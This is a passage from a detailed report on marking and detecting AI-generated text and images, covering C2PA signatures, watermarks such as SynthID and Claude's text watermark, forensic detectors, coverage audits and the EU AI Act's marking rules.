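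The standard does this with a pair of keys. When ChatGPT produces an image, OpenAI's software calculates a hash of it, puts the hash into a note about the image's origin, and signs the note with a private key that OpenAI keeps secret. It attaches a certificate containing the matching public key. The editor's software uses the public key to check the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. It then recalculates the hash to make sure that nobody has changed the image. The public key can verify signatures but can't create them, so having it doesn't let anyone forge a note. If a private key leaks, the issuer can revoke the certificate.

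Marking a file with metadata works only while the metadata stays with the file. OpenAI lists screenshots, format changes, uploads, downloads and resizing among the things that can remove or break it. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding SynthID, a watermark that can preserve a signal when the metadata is gone. The watermark survives screenshots, but detecting it requires a key that only certain companies have.

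### Watermarks that anyone can check with a public key

A provider could put the signature into the content itself. For text, its software could write an opening passage, calculate the passage's hash and sign the hash with the provider's private key. It would then write the rest in small chunks, generating new wording for each chunk until a public function of the chunk gave the next bit of the signature. Anyone could later read the bits and verify the signature with the public key, but only the provider could create a valid signature for a new opening passage.

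The difficulty is that the signature needs a long text. A compact signature might have 384 bits. If each bit took a five-token chunk, the signature alone would take up 1,920 tokens, or about 1,400 words, and the editor's account is only 300 words long. Predictable passages would need more room, because the software can't try different wording where only one continuation makes sense.

Editing is an even bigger problem. A signature is meant to fail if anyone changes what it covers, which is useful for files that people copy exactly, but a watermark has to survive small changes. If the reader corrected one word in the signed opening passage, the passage's hash would change and the signature would no longer match. Error-correction bits can repair some damage to the signature, but they make it even longer and can't restore the original opening.

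The design by Milis and colleagues uses one published key and one secret key. It avoids the long signature, but anyone with the published key can imitate the public half of the mark.

| Design | Who can detect the mark | Who could forge it | What happens if a key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret key for all | Anyone with the key or access to a detector that has it | Every provider | Every provider's mark becomes unreliable |
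| Common key with a payload | The same people, who also learn the provider's name | Every provider, even in a competitor's name | Every mark and every name becomes unreliable |
| Central service with separate keys | Anyone the service admits | The provider and the service | A provider's leak affects one mark, and a break-in at the service could affect all |
| Public-key watermark | Anyone | The holder of the private key | Outsiders can forge that provider's mark until it changes keys |
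| C2PA metadata | Anyone with software that supports it | The holder of the private key | Outsiders can sign as that provider until the issuer revokes the certificate |

For photographs, a central service with separate keys is the most practical watermark design today, and it works well alongside C2PA. Public-key watermarks would be better for an editor who doesn't want to depend on Google, but the text versions are not yet robust enough for material that people rewrite and paste into emails.

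### Google's reservations about the EU rules

Google signed the Code in July, but Massin warned in the announcement that more regulatory complexity, while the technology is still developing, could work against Europe's aims of competitiveness and simpler rules. She also feared that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to get clear context about what they see online.

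The first concern is partly valid for text. OpenAI introduced a new method two months after Article 50 began to apply, and outside researchers soon showed where it could be improved. A law prescribing SynthID-Text in August would have been premature. But the Code doesn't prescribe a watermark, and companies can share Google's if they want to.

The worry about labels applies mainly to the visible notices that publishers and other deployers must add, since hidden marks don't clutter anyone's screen. A common detector could reduce confusion because people would have fewer results to interpret.

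Google's plan may also need the law more than Massin's statement suggests. It depends on competitors choosing to mark their output, and the fear of losing customers once kept OpenAI from doing so. Aaronson had hoped that California would require everyone to mark, but the state left text out of its law. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May, before the EU's duty applied, but every large provider knew the duty was coming, so it is hard to say how voluntary the step was. OpenAI's text watermark was more clearly prompted by the law, since the company presented it as a response to the AI Act and declined to make it the default outside the EU.

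Google doesn't rely on shared marks alone. In May it also offered businesses a Content Detection API, which InfoQ describes as a tool for spotting images from Google's models and "other popular models". The tool looks for irregularities in pixels, noise and frequency patterns, so it can examine images from companies that have never adopted SynthID.

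## The view that marks will never cover all AI output

Google needs a tool that examines pixels because even a widely shared watermark can't identify images from a generator that doesn't add one. Sceptics think marks will never cover all AI output. They argue that some content will never be marked, because marking needs the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, and that a determined person can always remove a watermark. A watermark that nobody could remove would solve only the second problem.

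### Generators whose operators don't cooperate

Software adds a watermark like Claude's as it draws each token, and with an open-weight model that software runs on the user's machine. As Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, users can draw tokens directly from the model's own probabilities, which produces text without a watermark. Users don't need the key or any knowledge of how watermarks work to do this.

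Open-weight models are also hard to withdraw. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, with over 200 million downloads. A developer that starts marking its models now can't change the copies people already have, and EU law doesn't require someone who runs a copy privately to mark its output.

Most people who use generators that leave no mark have ordinary reasons, such as cost or privacy, but anyone who plans to deceive has an additional reason to choose one. Suppose newsrooms receive 1,000 AI photographs. People with nothing to hide made 950 with marked services, and people trying to fool an editor made 50 with unmarked models. A flawless watermark detector would find 95% of the AI photographs but none of the deceptive ones.

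Some people who use AI to deceive don't know about watermarks, and running a good image model at home to avoid them takes equipment and effort, so a detector will catch some careless fakes. Still, a detection rate measured on ordinary AI content will probably overstate how well marks work against deception.

### Why no watermark can be permanent

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as light editing. A strong watermark is one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the content significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the person who wants to remove the mark:

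- The person can judge how good any output is as a response to the original prompt.
- The person can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the watermarked output and *Q*(*x*, *y*) its quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem states that an efficient procedure exists which, with high probability, produces another output *y*′ that has no detectable watermark and is at least as good:

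*Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*)

The result holds whether the detector is public or secret. The person removing the watermark needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that made the content. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues also removed every text and image watermark they tried, with only minor loss of quality. They didn't test SynthID-Text, which Google published a year later, but the theorem applies to it wherever the assumptions hold.

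The assumptions are plausible for most content. Judging an essay is usually easier than writing one, and Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good answer, but such an answer can't be watermarked.

The theorem guarantees an output of equal quality, but not necessarily with the same content. That is enough for a student who wants a good grade and can hand in any good essay, or for a hoaxer who can use any convincing picture of a flood. It doesn't guarantee that a particular text will keep its exact meaning. The theorem also doesn't show that removing a watermark takes few resources, that it is convenient, or that people will bother. It leaves open how much editing a weak watermark can survive, and EU law requires no more than a weak one, since the watermark must be robust only as far as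 is technically feasible.

### What incomplete marking can still do

Defenders of marking reply that most AI content comes from ordinary users of large services, who don't remove the marks. Nemecek and colleagues note that Claude's text watermark is on by default and that users can't turn it off, so a resident who has Claude write a flood report will send marked text without choosing to. But Nemecek and colleagues also cite press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions in protest against the watermark, so some ordinary users may move to services or models without one.

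Incomplete marking also helps platforms that handle a lot of content. Suppose people upload a million images to a platform in a day, and AI made 300,000 of them. If 80% of the AI images have a mark that the platform can read, it can label 240,000 images automatically. AI made 60,000 of the remaining 760,000, so the AI share of unlabelled images falls from 30% to about 8%.

This is useful to someone who wants fewer AI pictures in their feed, or to a company that wants to keep AI output out of its training data. Zhang and colleagues give the second as a use for weak watermarks, and they also expect such watermarks to make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. But viewers may start to treat a missing label as a sign of authenticity. The 60,000 unlabelled AI images, which would include most of the deliberate fakes, would then be more convincing than before.

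### Watermarks built into a model's weights

A third reply is that if the developer of an open-weight model builds the watermark into the model's weights (parameters) before release, users have no separate marking step to leave out.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) describe one such method in *OpenStamp*. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which determines its probability. OpenStamp changes this layer so that some tokens score slightly higher, with the favoured tokens depending on the meaning of the text so far. The developer publishes the changed model and keeps the original last layer secret. To check a text of *T* tokens, the developer compares how likely each token is under the two versions:

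score = (1/*T*) × sum of log(probability in the marked model ÷ probability in the original)

Suppose the original model gives "grey" and "overcast" 50% each, and the marked model gives them 60% and 40%. A detector raises its score for each "grey" and lowers it for each "overcast". Over 400 such choices, the marked model would pick the favoured word about 240 times, and the original about 200. The difference is four standard deviations, so the detector could usually tell the texts apart.

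Watermarks are harder to preserve after release, because people routinely modify open-weight models. They compress them to fit on smaller computers, delete less important weights (pruning), merge several models into one, or train them further for a special purpose. In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing methods and found that most watermarks survived some of these changes but none was durable. Besides its developers, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp, a newer method, in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, using versions of the same two small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

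| Change after release | Marked texts detected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Compression | 100% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Compression or pruning | 86% to 95% | Shekhar and colleagues |
| Training to follow instructions (Llama only) | 100% of news text, 70% of replies to instructions | Bakshi and colleagues |
| 500 steps of further training on web text | 29% and 12% for the two models | Shekhar and colleagues |

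Shekhar and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens, while Bakshi and colleagues used 200 in their main tests, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the watermark survives compression well but survives further training badly, and people often download open-weight models to train them further.

Other methods show similar progress and limits. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports detecting 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500, at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 48% and 23% for the best rival methods. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first method designed to survive merging. The most optimistic report is *MarkTune* (2025), which found its watermark almost as detectable as one added during generation and very robust to changes in the model.

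Even a durable watermark would leave gaps. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that OpenStamp can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, because anyone could compare the two versions and find the watermark. The developer also has to choose to add it. The EU's code of practice encourages companies that publish models to support watermarking, but the "model watermarking" it describes happens while the system generates content, so someone running the model at home could leave it out. Detection also requires the developer's secret version of the model, so the editor would need a separate detector for each developer.

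Watermarks built into a model's weights could still mark the output of many people who download the model and run it with little or no change. They are much less likely to mark the output of the people sceptics worry about most, who can choose an older model or train a newer one further.

### How well software recognises unmarked AI text

Many sceptics prefer forensic detection, which needs nobody's cooperation. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues cited OpenAI's advice to teachers that AI detectors didn't work. The best text detectors have improved a great deal since then.

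In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one free one. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and restaurant reviews, and matching passages from each of four AI models. Pangram did best, misclassifying almost no medium or long passages, whether human or AI. The free detector often did no better than chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai as they were in June 2026. GPTZero did about as well as Pangram, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4% of the human passages as AI-written.

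Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran a harder test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce scientific abstracts to their key points, then rewrite the abstracts from those points. They tested the results with the same version of Pangram that Epoch AI had used.

| Test of Pangram | AI text | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
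|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Medium and long passages | Almost none | Almost none |
| Epoch AI | 500-word passages from simple prompts | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | 500-word passages imitating a particular author | 0 of 495 | 30 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewritten scientific abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |

Pangram rarely flagged human writing as AI in any of these tests, but the share of AI text it missed ranged from almost none to four in five. GPT-5's abstracts were the easiest to detect, and the hardest were from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Users of open-weight models can leave out a watermark.

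Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to find out why results vary so much. They trained each detector only on output from a company's earlier models and set it to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of the 20 new versions they could test this way, the detector caught at least 85% of the abstracts. But it caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A detector can therefore work well for months and then fail when a company releases a new model.

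Running a separate detector for each of the 23 versions caught nearly all the AI abstracts, but the false alarms added up, as they do when many watermark detectors are used together. The detectors together flagged 12% of human abstracts; they would have flagged about 21% if their errors had been independent. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the abstracts Muse-Glimmer wrote.

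Editing makes a detector's result ambiguous, as it does with watermarks. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model polished the prose, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80%, depending on the detector and the abstract's age. Those flags correctly indicated that AI had worked on the wording, but the research and ideas were the scientists'.

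Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, which needs particular caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely called them AI-written, but counting mixed and low-confidence verdicts as well raised its false-positive rate about tenfold.

For the editor's flood paragraph, which is too short for the EU's code to require a watermark, a good forensic detector is probably more useful than any watermark detector. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram distinguished almost perfectly between human and AI product reviews averaging fewer than 80 words. On the harder abstracts, it caught between 20% and 93% of the AI-written ones, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only 0.02% of human texts. The published SynthID-Text detector caught 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens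 with a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is rough because the texts and models were different, but it gives little support to the idea that a watermark is always the more reliable evidence.

### How well software recognises unmarked AI images

Images, by contrast, have plenty of room for a watermark, but forensic detectors often fail to detect pictures from new generators. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and the same number of real images, for *AIGI-26*. They ran 15 published detectors on them without further training. Most were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Several classified nearly every image as real, including one that correctly identified 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the AI images.

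The researchers then trained detectors on a small part of the collection. The best, their own design, reached 88.5% accuracy on the rest, a big improvement. But its training data included images from all 26 generators, and it still misclassified about one in ten real images as AI. In Google's own test of its partner watermark, the false-positive rate was one in 1,000.

Commercial detectors do better, though not as well as advertised. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested them on political deepfakes. The best, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of images correctly. Four tools scored below 65%, although several companies claimed more than 98% or 99%. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, and commercial services also did better than free detectors and general-purpose AI models.

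Accuracy figures like these can be misleading. Of the 100 images in that comparison, 79 were fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would have been 79% accurate. A detector's accuracy also varies from test to test. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) mentions a detector whose developers reported 89.2% accuracy but which scored 75% in a later independent test.

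Detectors also become less effective as generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on 10,866 images that people had identified as AI-generated in Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts. The share that detectors caught fell steadily from the 2023 images to the 2025 images, while the false-positive rate stayed about the same. An editor relying on an old detector would see no rise in false alarms and might not realise that it was missing more fakes.

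### Why the EU's code calls these tools immature

The Code lets companies that offer forensic detection limit access to verified experts until better tools exist, because Bontcheva and colleagues judged that forensic detection couldn't yet meet the AI Act's quality requirements.

For images, the later evidence supports that judgement. A tool isn't reliable if it wrongly flags one genuine photograph in ten, or robust if it fails on new generators. The case is less clear for text. The best detector's false-positive rate would satisfy most definitions of reliable, but a provider couldn't promise that the detector would recognise next month's models. A provider also has more control over a watermark it adds than over traces its models leave by accident. That is a reason not to replace marking with forensic detection, but an editor who wants to know whether any AI was involved can still use both.

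### Signing genuine photographs instead

Another proposal is to authenticate real recordings when they are made. A camera that supports the C2PA standard holds a private key and signs each picture with it, just as OpenAI signs images from ChatGPT.

Signing photographs depends on the cooperation of witnesses and photojournalists, who usually want others to believe them and so have a reason to use a camera that signs and to send the original file. Marking AI images, by contrast, depends partly on people who may want to deceive.

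A valid signature shows that the picture came from a device with that key and that nobody has changed the signed content since, but not that it depicts what its sender claims. The camera would also sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI image, or a real photograph of a different flood. Editing is another difficulty. The test images that Deshmukh and colleagues chose include real scenes that people had altered with AI on their phones. An editing app that supports C2PA can add such a change to the signed record, but other apps may break or remove the signature.

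Most of the difficulty comes from unsigned material, including pictures from older cameras and phones, and screenshots or re-saved copies of signed originals. A witness who fears being traced may also prefer to send a picture without its record.

A missing signature is stronger evidence that an image is AI-generated when more genuine photographs are signed. If 10% of genuine photographs reached the newsroom with a valid camera signature and no AI image did, 90% of genuine photographs and all AI images would lack one. A missing signature would then be only about 1.1 times as common among AI images, which is almost no evidence. If 90% of genuine photographs arrived signed, a missing signature would be ten times as common among AI images, and the editor would have good reason to ask questions. Until signatures are that common, treating unsigned pictures as suspect would mainly hurt people with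 old phones.

Written text has no moment of capture. The resident could sign the flood paragraph to show who vouched for it, but people can also sign words that a chatbot wrote.

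## How much AI output carries a readable mark

A missing mark is better evidence that content is not AI-generated if most AI output carries one. Coverage is the share of all AI output that carries a mark some available detector can read, and it is the first point on which the three views differ. Supporters of connected detectors or a shared watermark need coverage to be high, because neither plan can detect unmarked content. Sceptics think it will stay too low for a negative result to reassure the editor about the photograph or the flood report.

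Nobody has directly measured what share of AI output carries a readable mark. Google counts more than 180 billion items with its watermark, but no one knows the total number of AI images and videos. The evidence comes from researchers' tests of generators and from companies' own lists of what they mark.

### Image generators before marking became compulsory

For *Missing the Mark* (2026), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators in 2025, before EU law required any marking. They found the generators through Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, and generated at least two images with each. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht.

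The researchers read each system's documentation and any published code. They then checked the images with a metadata reader, C2PA's verification tool and the two watermark detectors they could obtain, one from Google and one from an open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%.

| Kind of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark | Of these, with a mark in only some images |
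|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Another company's model, used through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 5 |

Companies that ran their own models did far better at marking their output than those that built on someone else's. Most of the apps that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find those developers' watermark in the output of many of these apps.

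Visible labels were even rarer. Nine systems (18%) could add one, and they added it to every image, not just deepfakes. In five of the nine, users could remove the label by ticking a box or buying a subscription.

The audit gives each system equal weight, although ChatGPT makes far more images than a little-known phone app. If the ten systems with their own models had made 90% of all images, in equal shares, and the other 40 had made the rest, coverage would have been about 75% for original files, twice the audit's figure. For screenshots, it would have been only about 20%, because most of the marks were metadata, which screenshots don't keep. Of the ten, only Gemini and Stability AI's DreamStudio had a detectable watermark in the pixels. Some of the others had fingerprints, which might help to recover a lost record. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's adoption of SynthID in 2026 would raise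 the figure for screenshots to about 29%.

Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that they may have missed watermarks that companies hadn't disclosed. Undisclosed watermarks matter more for judging the companies than for measuring coverage, since the editor can't use a watermark that no outsider can detect. Some metadata may also have disappeared when the researchers saved images from systems without a download button, which would make the 38% slightly too low.

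### Audits and signatures since August 2026

No one appears to have repeated that audit since Article 50 began to apply. The nearest equivalent is an August 2026 test of detectors by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS. It covered 13 providers of images, video or audio, including Google, Meta, Midjourney, Suno and TikTok. The investigators found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

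The investigators published these results ten days after the EU duty began, when older systems had until December to comply, so the results reflect the start of the new rules. The investigators left out Anthropic because Claude doesn't make photorealistic images or videos. No comparable audit covers text.

Signatures to the Code give a rougher idea of which providers intend to mark their output. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* counted 82 signatories of the Code's section for providers in August, compared with 103 in November. Adobe, Stability AI and Runway are missing from the European Commission's list, along with xAI, Amazon and the other absentees already mentioned.

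But whether a company has signed is a poor guide to whether it marks its output. Eight of the ten systems with their own models marked their images in 2025, but only two of their owners, OpenAI and Google, have signed. Adobe hasn't, although its Firefly generator used both digitally signed metadata and a visible label. Of the five companies that Google names as SynthID partners, only OpenAI is a signatory.

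Amazon didn't sign the marking code, but it did sign the European Commission's separate code for general-purpose AI models. Meta signed the marking code but isn't on the list of signatories to the general-purpose code. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter of the general-purpose code.

None of the best-known Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the marking code. But they face a marking duty at home. China has required visible labels and metadata marks on AI text, images, audio and video since September 2025, and it penalises people who remove them (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*). An original image file from a Chinese service could reach the editor with a mark, but a screenshot or pasted text would lose the metadata.

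Among open-weight developers, Meta, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed, but Stability AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't. Black Forest Labs' signature could matter more than the company's size suggests because many image apps use its models, although the signature doesn't bind those apps.

| Provider | Signed the providers' section? | Text | Images, audio or video |
|---|---|---|---|
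| Anthropic | Yes | Watermark, worldwide | Signed metadata on image files; no audio or video |
| Google | Yes | Watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 | SynthID |
| OpenAI | Yes | Watermark announced in October 2026, by default only in the EU | Signed metadata and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio |
| Meta | Yes | Not known | Says it uses an invisible watermark and metadata on images |
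| Microsoft | Yes | Not known | Signed metadata on Bing's images in 2025 |
| Mistral | Yes | Not known | Signed metadata on Le Chat's images in 2025 |
| Adobe | No | Not applicable | Signed metadata and a visible label in 2025 |
| Midjourney | No | Not applicable | Metadata in 2025 |
| xAI | No | Not known | Metadata on images in 2025 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek | No | Not known for the EU | Not known for the EU |

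The table lists fewer marks for text than for images. Only three of these companies have announced a text watermark, and one of them doesn't apply it by default outside the EU. But their chatbots are among the most widely used, so a large share of AI text could still have a watermark.

### Which Claude output carries a mark

Claude is the best-documented case, because Anthropic publishes a table of its marked models. In August, Anthropic promised marks only for models launched from 2 August onwards. PPC Land noted that Anthropic gave no completion date for older models, which left a gap that could last until December. By early December, the table listed 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, all with a text watermark on Anthropic's own services.

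Anthropic says the watermark may be unreliable in six of the 19 models if someone changes the temperature, top_k or top_p from its default. The six are Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Top_k limits the model to a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top_p limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the caveat applies to any non-default value. A strict limit leaves the watermark with few choices to influence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the caveat also covers higher temperatures, which would give the watermark more choices.

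Developers who build their own products on Claude are the most likely to change these settings. A resident who writes a flood report in the Claude app will normally use the defaults, but one who uses a small company's writing tool can't know what settings that company chose. Desyatirikov found no trace of a watermark in Haiku 4.5, one of the six, even after Anthropic had listed it as marked.

Marking also differs between platforms, mostly for files. The text watermark is added as the model generates words, so it also appears when a business uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For Opus 3, the table confirms marking only on Anthropic's own services. Signed metadata requires Claude's file-generation features, which are available in the Claude apps, on Anthropic's developer platform (including its version on Amazon's cloud) and in Microsoft Foundry. If a company uses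 Claude through Google Cloud and turns the answers into PDFs with its own software, those PDFs would therefore contain watermarked text but not Claude's signed metadata.

Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, which UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes as a choice the law didn't require. This also affects European newsrooms. Suppose the reader forwarded a 300-word flood account that their cousin in Brazil had written with an AI tool. The text should have a watermark if the cousin used Claude, but probably wouldn't if the cousin used ChatGPT, because OpenAI's default applies only in the EU.

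Even if every new Claude response is watermarked, text that older models wrote before Anthropic updated them remains unmarked, and paraphrasing can remove the watermark from the rest. Some users want to remove it. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool claiming to do so collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, within a week of the announcement. Nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

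Anthropic's table is also self-reported. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider may switch its watermark off when text is too predictable, and that outsiders can't see what threshold Anthropic uses. The table lists which models support marking, but not what share of their responses carries a detectable mark.

### Whether other providers met the December date

The transition period for older generative systems ended on 2 December. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, published that day, Jarovsky (2026) reminded providers of the marking duty and the possible fines. No regulator appears to have published a list of the providers that have complied.

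Anthropic says it had updated its older models in time. Google had been marking Gemini's text for two years. According to CEPA, a policy institute, OpenAI was still testing a text watermark in September. OpenAI announced one in October. It isn't publicly clear whether text from Meta's, Microsoft's and Mistral's chatbots now has a watermark. These companies may have added one without announcing it, since a good watermark is invisible to readers.

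Companies that haven't signed the Code are even harder to assess, because outsiders have no similar set of published commitments to check them against. *Watermarking* (2026) quotes the Commission's description of the Code as the only recognised EU-wide framework for demonstrating compliance.

Byrne's report of continuing problems with checking text also suggests that some providers had not fully met the duty's detection requirement. The evidence so far suggests that the law has increased marking by the largest companies, but it doesn't show that the whole market met the deadline.

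### What coverage does to a negative result

To see the effect of coverage, suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 texts, half of them written by AI. Together, the available detectors catch 80% of marked texts and wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones. These numbers are all assumptions, since nobody knows the real values.

If 60% of the AI texts are marked, the detectors find 240 of the 300 marked texts and miss 60. They also find no mark in 198 of the 200 unmarked AI texts and 495 of the 500 human texts. AI wrote 258 of the 753 texts with no detected mark, so such a text still has about a 34% chance of being AI-made.

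| Share of AI texts with a mark | Texts with no detected mark | Of these, written by AI | Probability that such a text is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 495 | 50% |
| 20% | 911 | 416 | 46% |
| 60% | 753 | 258 | 34% |
| 95% | 615 | 120 | 20% |
| 100% | 595 | 100 | 17% |

If 20% of AI text is marked, the check adds little to what the editor already knew. At 95%, the check is useful, but one in five texts that pass it is still AI-made. Even if all AI text were marked, that share would be 17%, because the detectors miss one marked text in five.

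A simple formula gives nearly the same answers for other starting points. It uses odds, which are the probability that AI wrote the text divided by the probability that a person did, and it ignores the small effect of false positives:

odds after a negative result ≈ odds before × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

With 60% coverage and an 80% detection rate, a negative result cuts the odds that AI wrote a text by 48%. If AI had written only 10% of the newsroom's texts, the probability for a passing text would fall from 10% to between 5% and 6%. It would be that low mainly because AI wrote few of the texts to begin with, and only partly because of the check.

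The share of AI texts caught is coverage multiplied by the detection rate, so raising one helps little while the other is low. If detectors caught 39% of marked texts, as the published SynthID-Text detector did at 200 tokens, raising coverage from 60% to 95% would reduce the AI share of passing texts only from 43% to 39%. For short texts, a better detector would make more difference than universal marking.

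Coverage also depends on which detectors the editor has. If Claude wrote one in ten of the AI texts and the editor could check only for Claude's watermark, coverage would be 10% even if every provider marked everything. A negative result would lower the probability that a text is AI-written only from 50% to 48%. Connecting the detectors would increase coverage even if providers marked no more text.

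Detection rates are higher for photographs, so coverage is the main limit. If a detector finds 99% of marked images, 95% coverage would lower the 50% to about 6%. The remaining risk would come almost entirely from generators that don't mark their images.

### Whether people trust unlabelled content more

People who have seen AI labels on some pictures may assume, as they scroll, that a picture without one is real. Researchers first described this "implied truth effect" for fact-checks. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* recounts their finding that labelling some false news as false made people more likely to believe unlabelled false news and more willing to share it.

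Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether AI labels have the same effect. In April 2025, they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

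The labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer's rating from the middle of the unlabelled group's ratings to about the 39th percentile. Images without a label gained about one-fifth as much, which would move a typical rating to about the 52nd percentile. That gain is uncertain because the researchers had planned the sample size to detect much larger effects, and their participants were mostly young and well educated.

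*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments with similar results, in which 11,044 participants rated political news posts. Partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe true claims in posts with AI images. Explaining the labelling policy to people doesn't remove the implied truth effect, according to the research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

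Labelling every AI image might not solve the problem either. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people judged the claims in 24 social media posts, which paired real or AI images with true or false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. According to CISPA, a German research centre, people were more likely to trust false content when it had no label and to doubt true content when it had one.

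In the correctly labelled group, all the false posts without a label used genuine photographs, so none was missing a mark. If people trusted those posts more, they had taken the lack of an AI label as evidence that the caption was true, even though a real photograph of last year's flood can easily have a false caption.

The effect on unlabelled images is small, but whether it outweighs the benefit of labelling depends on how many AI images go unlabelled and how harmful they are. The platform in the earlier example receives 300,000 AI images in a day and labels 240,000 of them, four times as many as it misses. In the German experiment, the effect on a labelled image was about five times the effect on an unlabelled one. By this crude measure, labelling reduces misplaced trust about 20 times as much as it increases it. Partial labelling would do more harm than good only if the average unlabelled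 fake were at least 20 times as harmful as the average labelled AI image. That is possible, since most AI images are harmless and deliberate hoaxes aren't, but the experiments don't give much reason to abandon labels.

These experiments give a reason to be careful about what a checking tool reports. They all tested visible labels, which appear only if a platform or publisher turns the hidden mark into one. In two audits, Indicator found that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube did so unevenly. An editor who runs a detector gets an explicit message when it finds no watermark, and that could be more reassuring than the lack of a label. None of these experiments measured how people interpret such a message.

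## Who can run the detectors and check their results

The second dispute about universal detection is over access. People who can't check for a mark can't use it to find out whether a particular generator made something, let alone whether any AI did. The editor's newsroom can apply to use Anthropic's text detector, but the reader who sent the flood report, like most people, isn't eligible. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, provides a toy web page that shows how detection works but can't check real text from Claude.

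In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) added a fifth requirement, accessibility, to the four listed in Article 50(2), basing it partly on Article 50(5). The study defines accessibility as how easily people can verify a marking technique and correctly interpret its responses.

### The access that the Code requires

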